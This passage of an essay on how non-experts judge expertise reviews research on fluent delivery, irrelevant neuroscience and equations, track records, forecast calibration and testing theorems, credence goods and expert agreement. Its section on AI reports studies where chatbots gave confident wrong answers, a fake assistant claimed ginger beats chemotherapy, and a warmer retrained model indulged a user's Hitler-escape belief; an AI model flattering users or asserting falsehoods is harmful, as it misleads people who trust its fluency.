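The study makes a good story, but it was a weak experiment. It had no control group, so nobody knows how the same people would have rated a dull lecturer with the same script, or a real game theorist. The lecturer's CV may have affected the ratings as much as his charm. The questionnaire covered whether he seemed interested in his subject and used enough examples, but not whether what he said was true, so a listener could truthfully answer "yes" to those questions after an hour-long lecture that made no sense.

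Later experiments filled some of these gaps. For *The Dr. Fox Effect* (1975), Ware and Reed Williams recorded lectures that varied in how much content they covered and how expressively the lecturer delivered them. Students' ratings reflected the amount of content when the delivery was flat, but hardly did when it was lively. This is much better evidence than the original lecture because it shows that lively delivery can hide a difference in content that similar students would otherwise notice.

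In *The Doctor Fox Research (1973) Rerevisited* (2014), Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad showed the original video to new audiences, who again rated the lecture highly under several variations of the procedure. The students said they had enjoyed it, but when the researchers asked directly whether they had learned anything, most did not claim that they had. The famous result therefore replicates, but it gives little support to the popular conclusion that the audience mistook nonsense for knowledge.

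Fluent delivery can mislead people about how much they have learned, even when a lecture has real content. In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2013), Shana Carpenter and colleagues showed students a short video explaining why calico cats are nearly always female. In one version, the instructor stood upright, made eye contact and spoke without notes. In the other, she gave the same explanation hunched over her notes, reading haltingly. Students who saw the fluent version expected to remember about half of the explanation, while those who saw the halting version expected to remember about a quarter. On a test about ten minutes later, both groups remembered roughly a quarter.

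The students who saw the halting instructor therefore judged their learning about right, while the fluent instructor made the others overconfident. In 2018, Michael Toftness and colleagues also found that a fluent instructor raised students' confidence without improving their learning. These results show that a smooth delivery makes people think they have taken in more of an explanation than they have. The experiments used only true explanations, so they cannot show whether students would have accepted a false one more readily from the fluent instructor.

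### Brain scans and equations

Technical language should be harder to fake than good posture. Most people who can talk about frontal-lobe circuits have studied the brain, so a listener who takes the vocabulary as a sign of training will usually be right. But someone who knows a great deal about the brain can still say nothing relevant to the question.

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested whether people notice the difference between good and bad explanations. Participants read short descriptions of psychological findings, each with a good or bad explanation. One of these findings was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble setting aside their own point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they have to judge what others know, which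 restates the finding.

Some participants saw a version of the explanation with an added remark about brain scans and the frontal lobes. The remark did not explain why the mistake occurs. Participants then rated how satisfying they found each explanation, from −3 to +3.

The 81 novices could tell good explanations from bad, circular ones, but adding neuroscience made them less likely to do so. Without neuroscience, they rated bad explanations about −0.7 and good ones about +0.9. With it, the rating for good explanations barely changed, but the rating for bad ones rose to about +0.2. The gap between good and bad fell from about 1.6 points to about 0.7.

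A little training did not help. Weisberg and colleagues also tested 22 students in an introductory cognitive neuroscience course, and irrelevant neuroscience still impressed them at the end of it. But for 48 people with advanced training in the field, adding neuroscience did not raise their ratings of bad explanations, and it lowered their ratings of good ones. The student sample is small, but the result fits a familiar pattern in which beginners learn that the frontal lobes matter before they learn to recognize when they are irrelevant.

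The added remark made the explanations longer as well as more technical, so length might have explained their appeal. In *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2015), Weisberg, Jordan Taylor and Emily Hopkins separated the two effects. Participants preferred longer explanations and, independently of length, explanations with neuroscience. In a further experiment, participants saw a good explanation and a bad one side by side and generally chose the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience.

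Robert Michael and colleagues tested an earlier claim that pictures of brains make an argument more convincing. In ten experiments with nearly 2,000 participants, published in 2013 as *On the (Non)Persuasive Power of a Brain Image*, they found little or no effect. However, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor reported in 2016 that people tend to prefer explanations that mention a more basic science, even when the mention is irrelevant. This preference is not specific to neuroscience, and also appears, for example, when an explanation of something biological mentions chemistry. It may come from a reasonable belief that basic sciences often do explain things.

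Mathematics seems to have a similar effect on people who don't use it much. In *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2012), Kimmo Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of the research described in two real abstracts, one from anthropology and one from sociology. He added a sentence about a mathematical model to one abstract, chosen at random. The sentence included an equation that was taken from an unrelated paper and made no sense in the abstract.

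If the sentence had made no difference, about half the participants should have preferred the abstract that contained it. It was preferred by 46% of people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology, and by 62% of those from the humanities and social sciences. The second figure is only modestly above half in a group of about 80, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain. Many of these readers had degrees close to the subjects of the abstracts, and the equation was the only part they lacked the ability to judge.

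In each of these experiments, the people who were not swayed by unnecessary technical material were the ones who knew the subject it came from. Everyone else had to decide how much credit to give a paper for a sentence they could not understand. The mock jurors in the PCB trial, who were more impressed by credentials when the testimony was technical, had the same problem. Giving no credit for the parts of an argument one cannot understand would be safest, but it would often be unfair to real experts, who sometimes need an equation.

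### Fluent prose from AI systems

Fluent technical prose from a human writer is evidence of knowledge because it is hard to produce. The easiest way for a person to write like a cardiologist is to learn a lot of cardiology. An AI language model learns the style of expert writing from enormous amounts of text and can use it whether or not its answer is right. Training that rewards answers people find persuasive can strengthen this effect. The philosopher P. D. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots* (2024), surveys the strategies people use to decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge.

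In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed participants questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate how likely each answer was to be correct. Participants overestimated the models' accuracy, and with the explanations they could tell right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. Longer explanations made them more confident, although the answers were no more accurate.

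A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and these probabilities predicted which answers were right considerably better than the participants' estimates did. Steyvers and colleagues therefore changed the wording of the explanations to express more doubt when the model's probability was low. Participants' estimates then came closer to the models' real accuracy, and participants got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

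The confidence heuristic works among friends partly because the speaker sounds sure only when they have reason to be, and this restores that condition. It depends on the model's probabilities being informative and on the developer choosing to show doubt that a user might find off-putting.

Friendliness is another cue that has little to do with accuracy. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar built a fake AI health assistant that gave people false information. According to Digital Trends, in *AI chatbots can mislead you*, 477 people used the assistant, which claimed, for example, that ginger could outperform chemotherapy. One version made small talk, remembered details and typed its answers out gradually, and people trusted it more than a version that gave instant, impersonal replies. According to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*,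 the researchers' explanation is that conversation weakens people's usual assumption that machines lack human intuition and judgement. The two versions differed in several ways at once, so it is hard to say whether the small talk, the memory or the typing mattered most.

In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin found that people completing a difficult quiz with a chatbot were less susceptible to its invented answers when it was polite. Politeness is distinct from chattiness, and it may leave users more room to disagree.

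A warm style can also go with worse answers. The Cypriot newspaper Politis, in *Οξφόρδη* ("Oxford"), describes research from the Oxford Internet Institute in which Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues retrained five models to sound warmer. The warm versions made 10% to 30% more errors than the originals. When a user said he believed that Hitler had escaped to Argentina in 1945, the original model flatly rejected the idea. The warm one replied that many people believed it and mentioned declassified documents that supporters of the theory cite. If users trust a warmer model more, its tone misleads them about its accuracy.

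A way to check claims helps only if people use it. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, a button that offered to verify a chatbot's claim made almost no difference on its own. People who clicked it trusted the chatbot much less afterwards, but only half clicked it when given the choice. Lower trust was the right response because the claims were false. Habitual suspicion would be less useful if it lowered trust in true claims just as much.

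In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people genuine content and content in which a language model had invented some of the facts. A warning made them believe the invented content less but didn't significantly affect their belief in the genuine content. So people can apparently notice more than they usually do, at least when the invention leaves some trace in the text.

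### Following wrong advice

Most people use an AI system to finish a task, not to rate its explanations. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles with tempting wrong answers, like the bat-and-ball problem. In the first of their three experiments, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o. Without telling participants, the researchers had instructed the assistant to give the right answer on some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on the others, each with a short, confident explanation.

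People consulted the assistant on a little over half the puzzles, and did so about equally often whether its advice was going to be right or wrong. They followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time, so their discrimination was about 13 percentage points. Rejection was more informative than acceptance. If half the advice was right, about 54% of the advice people followed would have been right, while about 73% of the advice they rejected would have been wrong.

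These figures overstate how persuasive the assistant was. Its wrong answers were mistakes people tend to make on such puzzles by themselves, so some of those who "followed" wrong advice would have given the same answer anyway. Accuracy is a better measure of the harm. People working alone answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly, compared with 71.0% for those with access to the assistant when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

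The wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 points, and the right advice raised it by about 25. So even an assistant that was wrong half the time raised average accuracy slightly, to about 51%. If people went on using it in the same way, they would do better alone only if it were wrong more than about 64% of the time. It can be reasonable for people to defer to an adviser whose answers they can't judge, as long as the adviser is right often enough.

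People with access to the assistant were 77% confident in their answers on average, compared with 65% for those without it. Their confidence did not fall significantly when they happened to get more wrong advice. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow the wrong advice, and people who said they trusted AI were more likely to. Shaw and Nave found that the overall pattern persisted under time pressure, and also when people were paid for correct answers and given feedback on each puzzle.

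The Paris students did better than this, since none of them gave up a right answer to the bat-and-ball problem after reading an argument for a wrong one. They may have done better because they had committed to an answer before they saw anyone else's argument, while a person with an assistant can ask first and never work on the puzzle at all.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Thinking harder would not help much with these questions, and participants could always decline to answer. Some could also get advice from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose questions that this model nearly always got wrong.

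Participants in the first experiment declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time with it. In a later experiment with 812 people, the researchers also measured confidence. They offered some participants 10 cents for each correct answer, deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, and gave nothing for declining.

| | Declined to answer | Correct | Confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
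| No AI, no money at stake | 17% | 28% | 29.6 |
| AI available, no money at stake | 1% | 10% | 75.9 |
| No AI, money at stake | 21% | 33% | 37.7 |
| AI available, money at stake | 2% | 17% | 73.5 |

With money at stake, declining was the best choice for anyone who thought an answer was probably wrong. Over six questions, the participants without AI would have lost about 8 cents on average, and those with AI about 38 cents. Money did make people more careful. They asked for advice less often and gave more correct answers. In two further experiments that reminded participants of the payments at every question, those with AI also declined somewhat more often, but still only 7% or 8% of the time.

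Across the three experiments that measured accuracy, participants with nothing at stake were right 27.5% of the time without AI and 9.2% with it. Some participants must have had the right answer, or been able to reach it, and written down the model's answer instead, because accuracy should not have fallen if the model had only supplied guesses to people who had no idea. This also happened when the advice appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it, as it now does in many search engines.

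Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the level of knowledge at which people feel ready to respond. That is plausible, but no participant saw a model give halting answers, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of fluency from the effect of having any answer available. People might have copied a one-word answer just as readily.

The experiments also measure deference to errors, not the overall value of AI advice, because the researchers picked questions that the model got wrong. When they tried the questions on three stronger models, GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three were wrong about what Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway* but often right about the rest. Someone who copied their answers would probably have scored better than someone working alone, but would have had no warning that the answer about Monica was wrong.

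## Track records and tests of prediction

A listener who can't follow an argument and distrusts a confident manner can still ask how often the speaker has been right before. Goldman thinks this track record may be the novice's best evidence. An astronomer's charm may attract an audience, for example, but it doesn't affect whether an eclipse occurs when she predicted.

Goldman argues that novices can sometimes use an expert's track record, even though the expert's past answers are claims about a field they don't know. His reason is that esoteric claims, which only experts can assess, can become exoteric, meaning that novices can check them too. For example, a novice can't now assess a prediction that there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there at the time will be able to see whether it happens. If an astronomer keeps making correct predictions that other people could not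 have made, a novice can conclude that she knows something they don't, without learning what it is.

A non-expert deciding now whether to trust an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse in 2130 can check the eclipses she predicted earlier. This check assumes that the new prediction is similar to the earlier ones. That assumption is safe for eclipses, which all depend on the same kind of calculation. It is less safe for an economist who has correctly predicted inflation a month ahead and is now predicting the state of the economy in 2060.

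Goldman also discusses repairs and medical treatment, where a novice can watch a broken system start working again. He points out that lucky guesses are unlikely when a question has many possible answers, and a patient needs to know which of tens of thousands of medicines will help. Suppose a good doctor picks an effective medicine 70% of the time, while a quack choosing at random does so once in 1,000 tries. A single success would then favour the doctor by 700 to 1. But patients see whether they recover, not whether the medicine worked, and many illnesses go away by themselves. If 90% of the doctor's patients recover and 60% of the quack's do, one recovery favours the doctor by only 1.5 to 1. Goldman allows for this by asking whether treated systems recover faster than untreated ones, but a patient can't make that comparison from a single illness.

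### Records that mislead

Novices often have no record to consult. Goldman says that a juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to look up how the two expert witnesses did in earlier cases. Huang lists further difficulties in *Track Records*. Laypeople see only a fraction of what a scientist has believed, and may be unable to tell whether those beliefs were correct. Scientists may prefer to share their controversial views, since their well-established ones attract less interest. The best scientists may also choose the hardest questions and so be wrong more often.

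The last problem can reverse a ranking. Suppose one surgeon operates on 90 high-risk patients, of whom 72 survive, and 10 low-risk patients, who all survive. A second surgeon operates on 10 high-risk patients, of whom 6 survive, and 90 low-risk patients, of whom 81 survive. The first surgeon has a higher survival rate with both high-risk patients (80% against 60%) and low-risk patients (100% against 90%), yet her overall rate is 82% and his is 87%. A patient who compared only the overall rates would choose the wrong surgeon.

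### How long a record needs to be

Luck is a problem even when the record is complete and the questions are equally hard. Suppose a forecaster answers 70% of yes/no questions correctly, where someone flipping a coin would get half right. A test that passes the coin-flipper at most 5% of the time and the forecaster about 80% of the time needs about 37 questions, with a pass mark of 24. If the forecaster is right only 60% of the time, the test needs about 153 questions, and at 55% it needs about 616. Answering 616 questions at one a week would take almost twelve years.

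Passing the test may still be weak evidence of skill if skilled forecasters are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidates can get 70% of questions right and the other 950 are flipping coins. About 40 of the skilled candidates and about 47 of the coin-flippers will pass the 37-question test.

Picking out the best record afterwards is even riskier. If 1,024 people guess the answers to ten yes/no questions, one of them on average will get all ten right. Someone with 70% accuracy has less than a 3% chance of doing so. If ten such people joined the 1,024 guessers, a perfect score would still be about three and a half times as likely to come from a guesser as from one of them. A dishonest tipster can produce the same record by telling 512 people that a share will rise and 512 that it will fall, then repeating the split among only those who got the right tip. After ten rounds, one person has received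 ten correct predictions and doesn't know about the other letters.

Huang shows that early luck can also spread. In a computer simulation, a community of scientists tries to estimate how often a coin lands heads. Each scientist tosses the coin once per round and can see how well the others have predicted the tosses so far. The scientists differ in how well they reason from what they see. In one version of the model, they rely only on their own tosses, while in another they also move their estimates towards those of the colleagues with the best records.

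Listening to the best performers made the community less accurate on average, and the most influential scientists were no longer reliably the most accurate. Some scientists had good early records by luck, and their errors spread to the rest. By the time the records were long enough to be informative, the scientists' opinions had become so similar that it was hard to tell them apart by their records. Accuracy improved greatly when scientists waited for 50 tosses before listening to anyone, as the sample sizes above would suggest.

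This model describes experts judging each other, so it does not show that a layperson goes wrong by consulting a long record. It is more worrying for a layperson who has no record to consult and trusts whichever scientist the others seem to follow. Huang also discusses a model by Bruner and Holman in which people learn slowly whom to consult, and the reliable scientists eventually guide the rest. The harm from early luck therefore depends on how quickly people act on it.

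### Saying "50%" every day

Many experts give probabilities, which are harder to score. If a forecaster says there is a 25% chance of rain and it rains, she was not necessarily wrong. A common solution is to check whether she is calibrated, meaning that it rains on about 25% of the days when she says 25%, about 70% of the days when she says 70%, and so on.

Checking predictions against outcomes can expose bad forecasters. In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) quote results from psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected predictions about politics and markets between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave rosy outcomes a probability of 65%, but only 15% happened. Pessimists gave bleak outcomes a probability of 70%, but only 12% happened.

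A forecaster can be calibrated but useless. If it rains every second day, someone who forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, and so is someone who forecasts 100% before each rainy day and 0% before each dry one. Foster and Hart (2022) use this example in *Calibeating* to argue for judging experts by the Brier score instead. This score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0. Lower scores are better.

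The Brier score is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. The calibration score measures how far each forecast is from the actual frequency of rain on the days when the forecaster gave it. The refinement score measures how mixed those days were, and is zero if the days with the same forecast were all wet or all dry.

| Forecast before wet days | Forecast before dry days | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
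|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The forecaster in the last row is badly calibrated, since it always rains when she says 75%. But she can tell wet days from dry ones, and a listener who noticed the pattern could correct her numbers. Foster and Hart prove that a simple correction works in general. Each time she gives a forecast, the listener replaces it with how often it rained on the earlier days when she gave the same one. In the long run, this removes the part of her Brier score due to poor calibration, whatever the weather does. The listener needs her past forecasts and a record of the rain, but doesn't need to know any meteorology.

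Calibration still has some value. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) show that people who act on calibrated forecasts, whatever they use them for, could not have done better in the long run by consistently treating "70%" as if it meant some other number. But if it rains on half of all days, a forecast of "50%" every day is calibrated, and a person who relies on it will either always carry an umbrella or never carry one.

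### Passing a test without knowing anything

In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra showed that a forecaster using only past weather can be almost certain to be calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather turns out to be. Their method doesn't even require knowing that it rains half the time, as a forecaster who always says "50%" must.

The method has to involve chance. Otherwise, an opponent who controlled the weather could make it dry whenever the forecast chance of rain was 50% or higher and wet whenever it was lower, and the forecasts would be badly wrong. The proof treats forecasting as a game against such an opponent and relies on the minimax theorem, which rock-paper-scissors illustrates. If you knew the odds with which your opponent would play each move, you could always choose a move that at least broke even on average. The theorem says that there must then be a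 single random strategy that at least breaks even on average against every opponent, even if you don't know their odds. In rock-paper-scissors, that strategy is to play each move a third of the time.

The argument for forecasting, which Foster and Vohra set out in their 2011 survey, has the same form.

1. Nature chooses the weather for a long run of days, possibly at random, and the forecaster tries to keep the calibration score low.
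2. Suppose the forecaster knew the odds that Nature was using. Each day, he could work out the probability of rain and announce it, rounded to one of a fixed list of values. After enough days, he would almost certainly be close to calibrated.
3. So he has a good reply to any odds that Nature might use, provided he knows them.
4. By the minimax theorem, he also has a single random strategy that does about as well against every possible sequence of weather, without knowing the odds.

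Stricter tests don't necessarily solve the problem. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that it affects a very large class of tests. Suppose that a test always gives its verdict after a fixed number of days, and that a forecaster who announces the true probabilities will pass with at least 95% probability, whatever those probabilities are. Then a forecaster who knows nothing also has a strategy that passes with at least 95% probability, whatever happens. The proof again uses the minimax idea. Since the forecaster could pass by announcing Nature's odds if he knew them, he also has a random strategy that passes when he doesn't.

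Pomatto (2021), in *Testable forecasts*, gives an example of how little a forecaster may need to say to pass a test. Suppose a tester compares each forecaster with a benchmark that treats ten days of weather as ten tosses of a fair coin. The benchmark gives each of the 1,024 possible sequences of wet and dry days a probability of 1 in 1,024. A forecaster passes if he gave the sequence that occurred a higher probability than the benchmark did. An ignorant forecaster can pick one sequence at random, call it impossible, and give each of the others a probability of 1 in 1,023. He then passes unless that sequence occurs, so his chance of passing is 99.9%.

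The tester could defeat this trick by requiring forecasters to beat the benchmark by a wide margin. But if the weather behaved like a fair coin, an expert who knew this and said so would fail too. The theorems are based on this difficulty, since a test lenient enough to pass a real expert however the weather behaves can also pass someone who is making up forecasts.

*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) extended the result to testers who can collect data for as long as they like before rejecting anyone. The paper begins with a weak test that checks only whether the average forecast is close to the overall frequency of rain. An ignorant forecaster can pass it by saying "50%" on the first day, then "100%" whenever his forecasts so far have been too low on average and "0%" whenever they have been too high. The sum of his forecasts never differs from the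 number of rainy days by more than 0.5, so after 100 days his average forecast is within half a percentage point of the actual frequency.

Their theorem covers far more demanding tests, under three assumptions.

- A forecaster who announces the true probabilities is unlikely to fail, whatever the truth is.
- The tester uses only the forecasts and outcomes so far, and ignores what the forecaster would have said if the weather had been different or what he expects later on.
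- The forecaster knows the test, or at least the odds with which the tester will choose each of several tests.

An ignorant forecaster then has a strategy for passing with almost the same probability as someone who knows the truth. Dropping the second assumption can help, because an ignorant forecaster who must provide a complete theory at the start, covering every possible course of events, cannot count on passing some tests. But most forecasters don't offer such a theory, and Foster and Vohra note that an ignorant forecaster could take an extremely long time to fail some of these tests.

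These theorems show that a strategy for passing the tests without knowledge exists, but they don't show that pundits use one, and Tetlock's optimists and pessimists clearly didn't. A forecaster can also pass without being useful, as the one who always says "50%" shows. The theorems do mean that a tester who makes no assumptions about the subject can't certify a single forecaster as knowledgeable, however much data the tester has.

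A novice who doesn't know how predictable the weather is can't tell whether a forecaster's Brier score of 0.25 is bad. The score is poor if rain reliably falls every second day, but it is the best anyone can expect if rain is as unpredictable as a coin toss.

### Comparing two forecasters

The novice can, however, compare the scores of two forecasters. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, suggest looking at the days when they disagree. If one keeps forecasting a 40% chance of rain on days when the other says 30%, at least one must eventually fail, because it can't rain on both 40% and 30% of those days. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass in the long run. An ignorant rival will fail except under a set of possible truths that is small in a technical sense, though such a set isn't necessarily improbable.

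In the same year, Al-Najjar and Weinstein proved in *Comparative testing of experts* that a simple test can identify which of two experts is informed, to any desired degree of reliability and within a fixed time. Like a reputation, the test favours whichever expert gave a higher probability to what happened.

Suppose a fair coin toss each morning decides whether the chance of rain that day is 90% or 10%. A forecaster who can't see the coin can say "50%" every day. Those are the correct odds given what he knows, so any test that passes everyone who gives the true odds, whatever they are, has to pass him. An expert who sees the coin says "90%" or "10%". If the more likely weather occurs on nine of ten days, her forecasts assign the actual weather about 40 times the probability that his do. Al-Najjar and Weinstein trace their result to this kind of difference. With only one forecaster, choosing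 the odds at random makes no difference, because it just produces other odds, but it matters once somebody knows which odds were chosen.

A newspaper reader learns nothing from comparing forecasters when they agree. Feinberg and Stewart also assume that the forecasters announce their forecasts simultaneously, so that neither can copy the other that day, and the stronger results require one of them to know the truth. Foster and Vohra describe later work by Olszewski and Sandroni, which found that several ignorant forecasters can still pass a test designed to pick out one who knows the truth. Two ignorant forecasters will almost never both pass a stricter test by Feinberg and Stewart, but some true experts will fail it. A comparison can therefore show that one pundit is better than another without showing that the better one is good.

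### Narrowing what could be true

Testers usually know something about the subject that they can use in a test. If everyone accepts that the chance of rain is the same every day, the tester can require the forecaster to state that chance at the start, then check it against the share of wet days. A forecaster who doesn't know the chance has to guess and will probably be wrong. Pomatto works out exactly which assumptions make testing possible. Stewart shows that testing can also work if the tester starts with beliefs about which truths are likely and accepts a risk of failing a true expert that is small according to those beliefs.

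An expert whose theory is correct but violates such assumptions will fail the test. Olszewski and Sandroni add that a tester who could safely make very strong assumptions would hardly need the expert. In the example with a constant chance of rain, the tester could estimate that chance by counting wet days for a year.

### Limits on computing power

The minimax argument shows that a strategy exists but puts no limit on the calculation needed to carry it out. Fortnow and Vohra (2009), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, describe a test that is quick to run, but an ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing it only by solving very hard computational problems.

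Fortnow and Vohra explain the idea with a simpler test based on factoring, or finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a larger number. The tester reads the sequence of wet and dry days as a code for a large number followed by a list of smaller ones. If the list is the correct set of prime factors, the forecaster fails unless he gave it a reasonable probability after seeing the large number. An expert who knows the true probabilities is unlikely to fail, because events she correctly considers improbable rarely happen. But to be sure of passing, an ignorant forecaster has to give a reasonable probability to the correct factors of any number that might come up. His forecasts would then provide a way to factor large numbers, and much of modern cryptography depends on nobody being able to do that quickly.

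This test is impractical for judging meteorologists, because real weather does not encode prime factors, but it shows that the ignorant forecaster in Sandroni's theorem may need an unrealistic amount of computing power. Limits on computing power do not always stop a charlatan, however. Chung, Lui and Pass (2013) proved in *Can theories be tested?* that if an efficient algorithm could generate the outcomes, then an efficient charlatan can pass every efficient test that true experts pass.

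### Repairs that nobody needed

All these tests assume that the outcome eventually becomes known. In 1973, the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni pointed out in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* that for some services, the client never finds out. They used the term "credence" qualities for qualities that a buyer can't judge even after the purchase, and economists now call such services credence goods. One of their examples is the removal of an appendix. The operation was right if the appendix was diseased, but the patient will feel the same afterwards either way.

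This complicates Goldman's example of repairs. A driver can see that her car now starts, but not whether it needed the new alternator she paid for. A mechanic who replaces every part that could be at fault may have an excellent record of getting cars to start. His customers could sincerely recommend him, and their recommendations would be accurate about everything they could observe.

Rudolf Kerschbamer, Daniel Neururer and Matthias Sutter tested how repair shops behave in this position in *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers in markets for credence goods* (2016). They took computers with a known fault to shops in Austria. The average bill was about €70 when the customer did not mention insurance, and more than 80% higher when the customer said an insurer would pay. The difference came mainly from unnecessary parts and from billing for more working time than the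 repair took.

Some shops may have thought insured customers wanted a more thorough job, which could explain some of the extra parts but not the overstated hours. An ordinary customer would have had little chance of noticing either. The researchers could tell because they knew what was wrong with each computer before taking it in.

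## Credentials, agreement among experts, and interests

A patient may never find out whether she needed an operation, but she can still look up the qualifications of the surgeon who recommended it, ask what other surgeons think of him, get a second opinion and find out who pays him. She can do all of this without following a medical argument or waiting for a result.

Goldman treats credentials as a kind of agreement. Established authorities certify trainees who have mastered what the authorities consider the field's basic methods and who know, or at least believe, what the authorities consider its basic facts. A medical licence therefore shows that doctors consider its holder competent, just as an astrologer's diploma, which may have taken as long to earn, shows that astrologers consider its holder competent. The licence is better evidence of expertise only if the people who award it know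 more, and a patient can't learn that from the licence itself.

Goldman's solution is to start with experts whose results anyone can see. If a few people have repeatedly done what others can't, the people they train probably have similar knowledge. These proven experts can also vouch for experts they didn't train. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, gives the example of aeronautical engineers. He can barely understand their statements about aircraft, but planes rarely crash. That gives him a reason to trust the profession's standards, and so to trust the licence of an engineer he knows nothing else about.

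This works less well in fields without such visible results. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued in 1994 that the expertise of mental health professionals was scientifically very doubtful, despite the importance their profession attached to credentials.

### What a second opinion adds

Goldman uses Bayesian reasoning to work out how much weight a novice should give to other experts' agreement. Suppose an expert asserts a claim 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. A novice who starts with even odds and hears the expert assert the claim should multiply those odds by 80/20, or 4. This gives odds of 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

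A second expert now makes the same claim. Since the first has already spoken, the novice should ask how much more likely the second is to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. If H is the claim, and X and Y are the events that the first and second experts assert it, the rule is:

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

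The first bracket is the 4 from before. The second depends on how the second expert came to agree.

| Second expert | Agrees when the first is right | Agrees when the first is wrong | Second bracket | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forms her own view | 80% | 20% | 4 | 94% |
| Usually follows the first, but catches some errors | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 86% |
| Repeats whatever the first says | 100% | 100% | 1 | 80% |
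| Repeats it 40% of the time, true or not | 40% | 40% | 1 | 80% |

In the first row, the experts are conditionally independent, meaning their opinions are linked only through the truth of the matter, and the odds rise to 16 to 1. In the last two rows, the second expert adds nothing. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector" of the first. As the last row shows, a reflector may disagree with the first expert more often than she agrees. Her agreement still adds no evidence if it is just as likely when the first expert is wrong as when he is right.

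Counting the experts on each side can therefore give the wrong answer. Suppose ten doctors recommend an operation and two advise against it, but nine of the ten are repeating what the tenth told them. The two who advise against it reached their conclusions separately. If each independent opinion shifts the odds by a factor of 4, the odds are 4 to 1 against the operation. Goldman says he would not give creationism more credence if creation scientists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he thinks creation scientists depend more on their opinion leaders.

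A novice can't easily tell which row of the table applies. Frequent agreement doesn't show that experts are copying each other, because good experts often agree anyway. Two experts with the 80% and 20% figures who have never met would give the same verdict 68% of the time. Shared mistakes would be better evidence of copying, but a novice usually can't recognize them.

Goldman says the novice can look instead at how the second expert reached her view. She may have run a separate experiment, or listened to the first expert's reasons and found that the objections to them failed. He thinks novices can often presume some independence among scientists, who are supposed to criticise each other. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that a novice with no evidence either way could assume independence. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field have very often learned from the same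 third person. He concludes that near-unanimity may well be good evidence, but that a novice often has no good reason to side with a modest majority.

### Followers who choose well

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general. He argues that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples of gurus and rumours are unconvincing. He defends, with qualifications, siding with the view that more experts hold.

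The principle can fail when a follower who never checks a claim has chosen carefully whom to follow. Suppose a novice thinks an adviser is equally likely to be good, with the 80% and 20% figures above, or useless, asserting true claims and false claims each 50% of the time. The adviser's word alone then raises the probability of a claim from 50% to 65%. The novice now meets a client who repeats everything the adviser says but chose him after years of comparing advisers. If such a client would have stayed with a good adviser 90% of the time and with a useless one 30% of the time, the probability of the claim rises to 72.5%.

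Goldman's formula gives the same answer, so this result doesn't refute his arithmetic. In this example, the client's agreement is more likely when the claim is true, because she is more likely to have stayed with an adviser who gets things right. Her agreement can therefore be evidence for the claim even if she believes whatever he says, but it adds nothing if the novice already knows how good the adviser is.

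Experts can also depend on the same source without merely repeating it. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas* ("Disagreement and deference to experts"), describe the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's distinction between complete and partial dependence. A student who copies a classmate's answer to a maths exercise depends on the classmate completely. Two specialists who believe a claim because they have read the same new book depend on it only partly, since each has used her own training to judge whether the book is sound. A novice therefore has more reason to believe the claim after hearing it from both specialists than from only one.

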